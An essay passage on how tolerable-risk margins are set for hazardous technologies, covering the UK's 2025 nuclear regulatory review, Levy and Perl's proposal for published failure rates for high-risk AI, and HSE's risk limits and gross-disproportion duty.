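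The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends that the British government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The government is adopting all the review's recommendations and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. Elected ministers have a better claim than regulators to make this value judgement. But the review's stated purpose is to correct an overly conservative culture, so democratic control may well produce smaller margins.

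When the law doesn't set a margin, developers choose their own, as AI companies do with their capability thresholds. Developers have the most information, but also the most to gain from a small margin. A principle from Maheshwari and Nyholm, which van de Poel includes in his list, rules out imposing a risk if doing so gives the imposer arbitrary power over other people's safe options. By that standard, a company that can raise its robots' speed limit whenever it likes wrongs pedestrians even while the robots drive slowly.

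### Does a published number license harm?

Levy and Perl want a public authority to announce an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI in advance, because engineers cannot derive one from measurements. They compare it to a speed limit, which implies that society tolerates the accidents that happen even when drivers obey it. They argue that stating the rate explicitly is more honest and lets people affected by the system contest it.

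Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has set such rates for high-risk AI. Authorities have published comparable figures for rockets and drones, so the task is possible. But Levy and Perl point out that many uses of AI have no accident record or public consensus to start from, so the authority would have to build that consensus. They want standards bodies such as IEEE and ISO to turn the agreed rates into technical standards, which would leave industry members with influence over how developers measure compliance.

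Companies could treat a published failure rate as permission to fail that often. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a company's robots are ten times safer, the company could save money by letting them get worse. Many drivers treat a speed limit, which is Levy and Perl's example, as the normal speed. Levy and Perl also suggest that a certified rate could become a legal benchmark, which a company might cite against the people it injures. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, consultants who work with such figures, criticize their use in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

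HSE's experience is more reassuring. It says its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. But these are averages, and some people may face much greater risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, but HSE was still concerned about tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks.

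British companies also had a legal duty to keep reducing risks that were already below the limit, and this duty probably matters more than the limit. They could refuse a safety measure only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the town where everyone shares the risk, slowing the robots costs £667,000 and prevents £500,000 of harm. A cost one third higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the robots would probably have to slow down.

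The 2025 review would replace this test with a test of what is "proportionate", according to *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Under the new test, the company might be allowed to keep the higher speed. The published limit would not change, but the company would have less reason to stay well below it.
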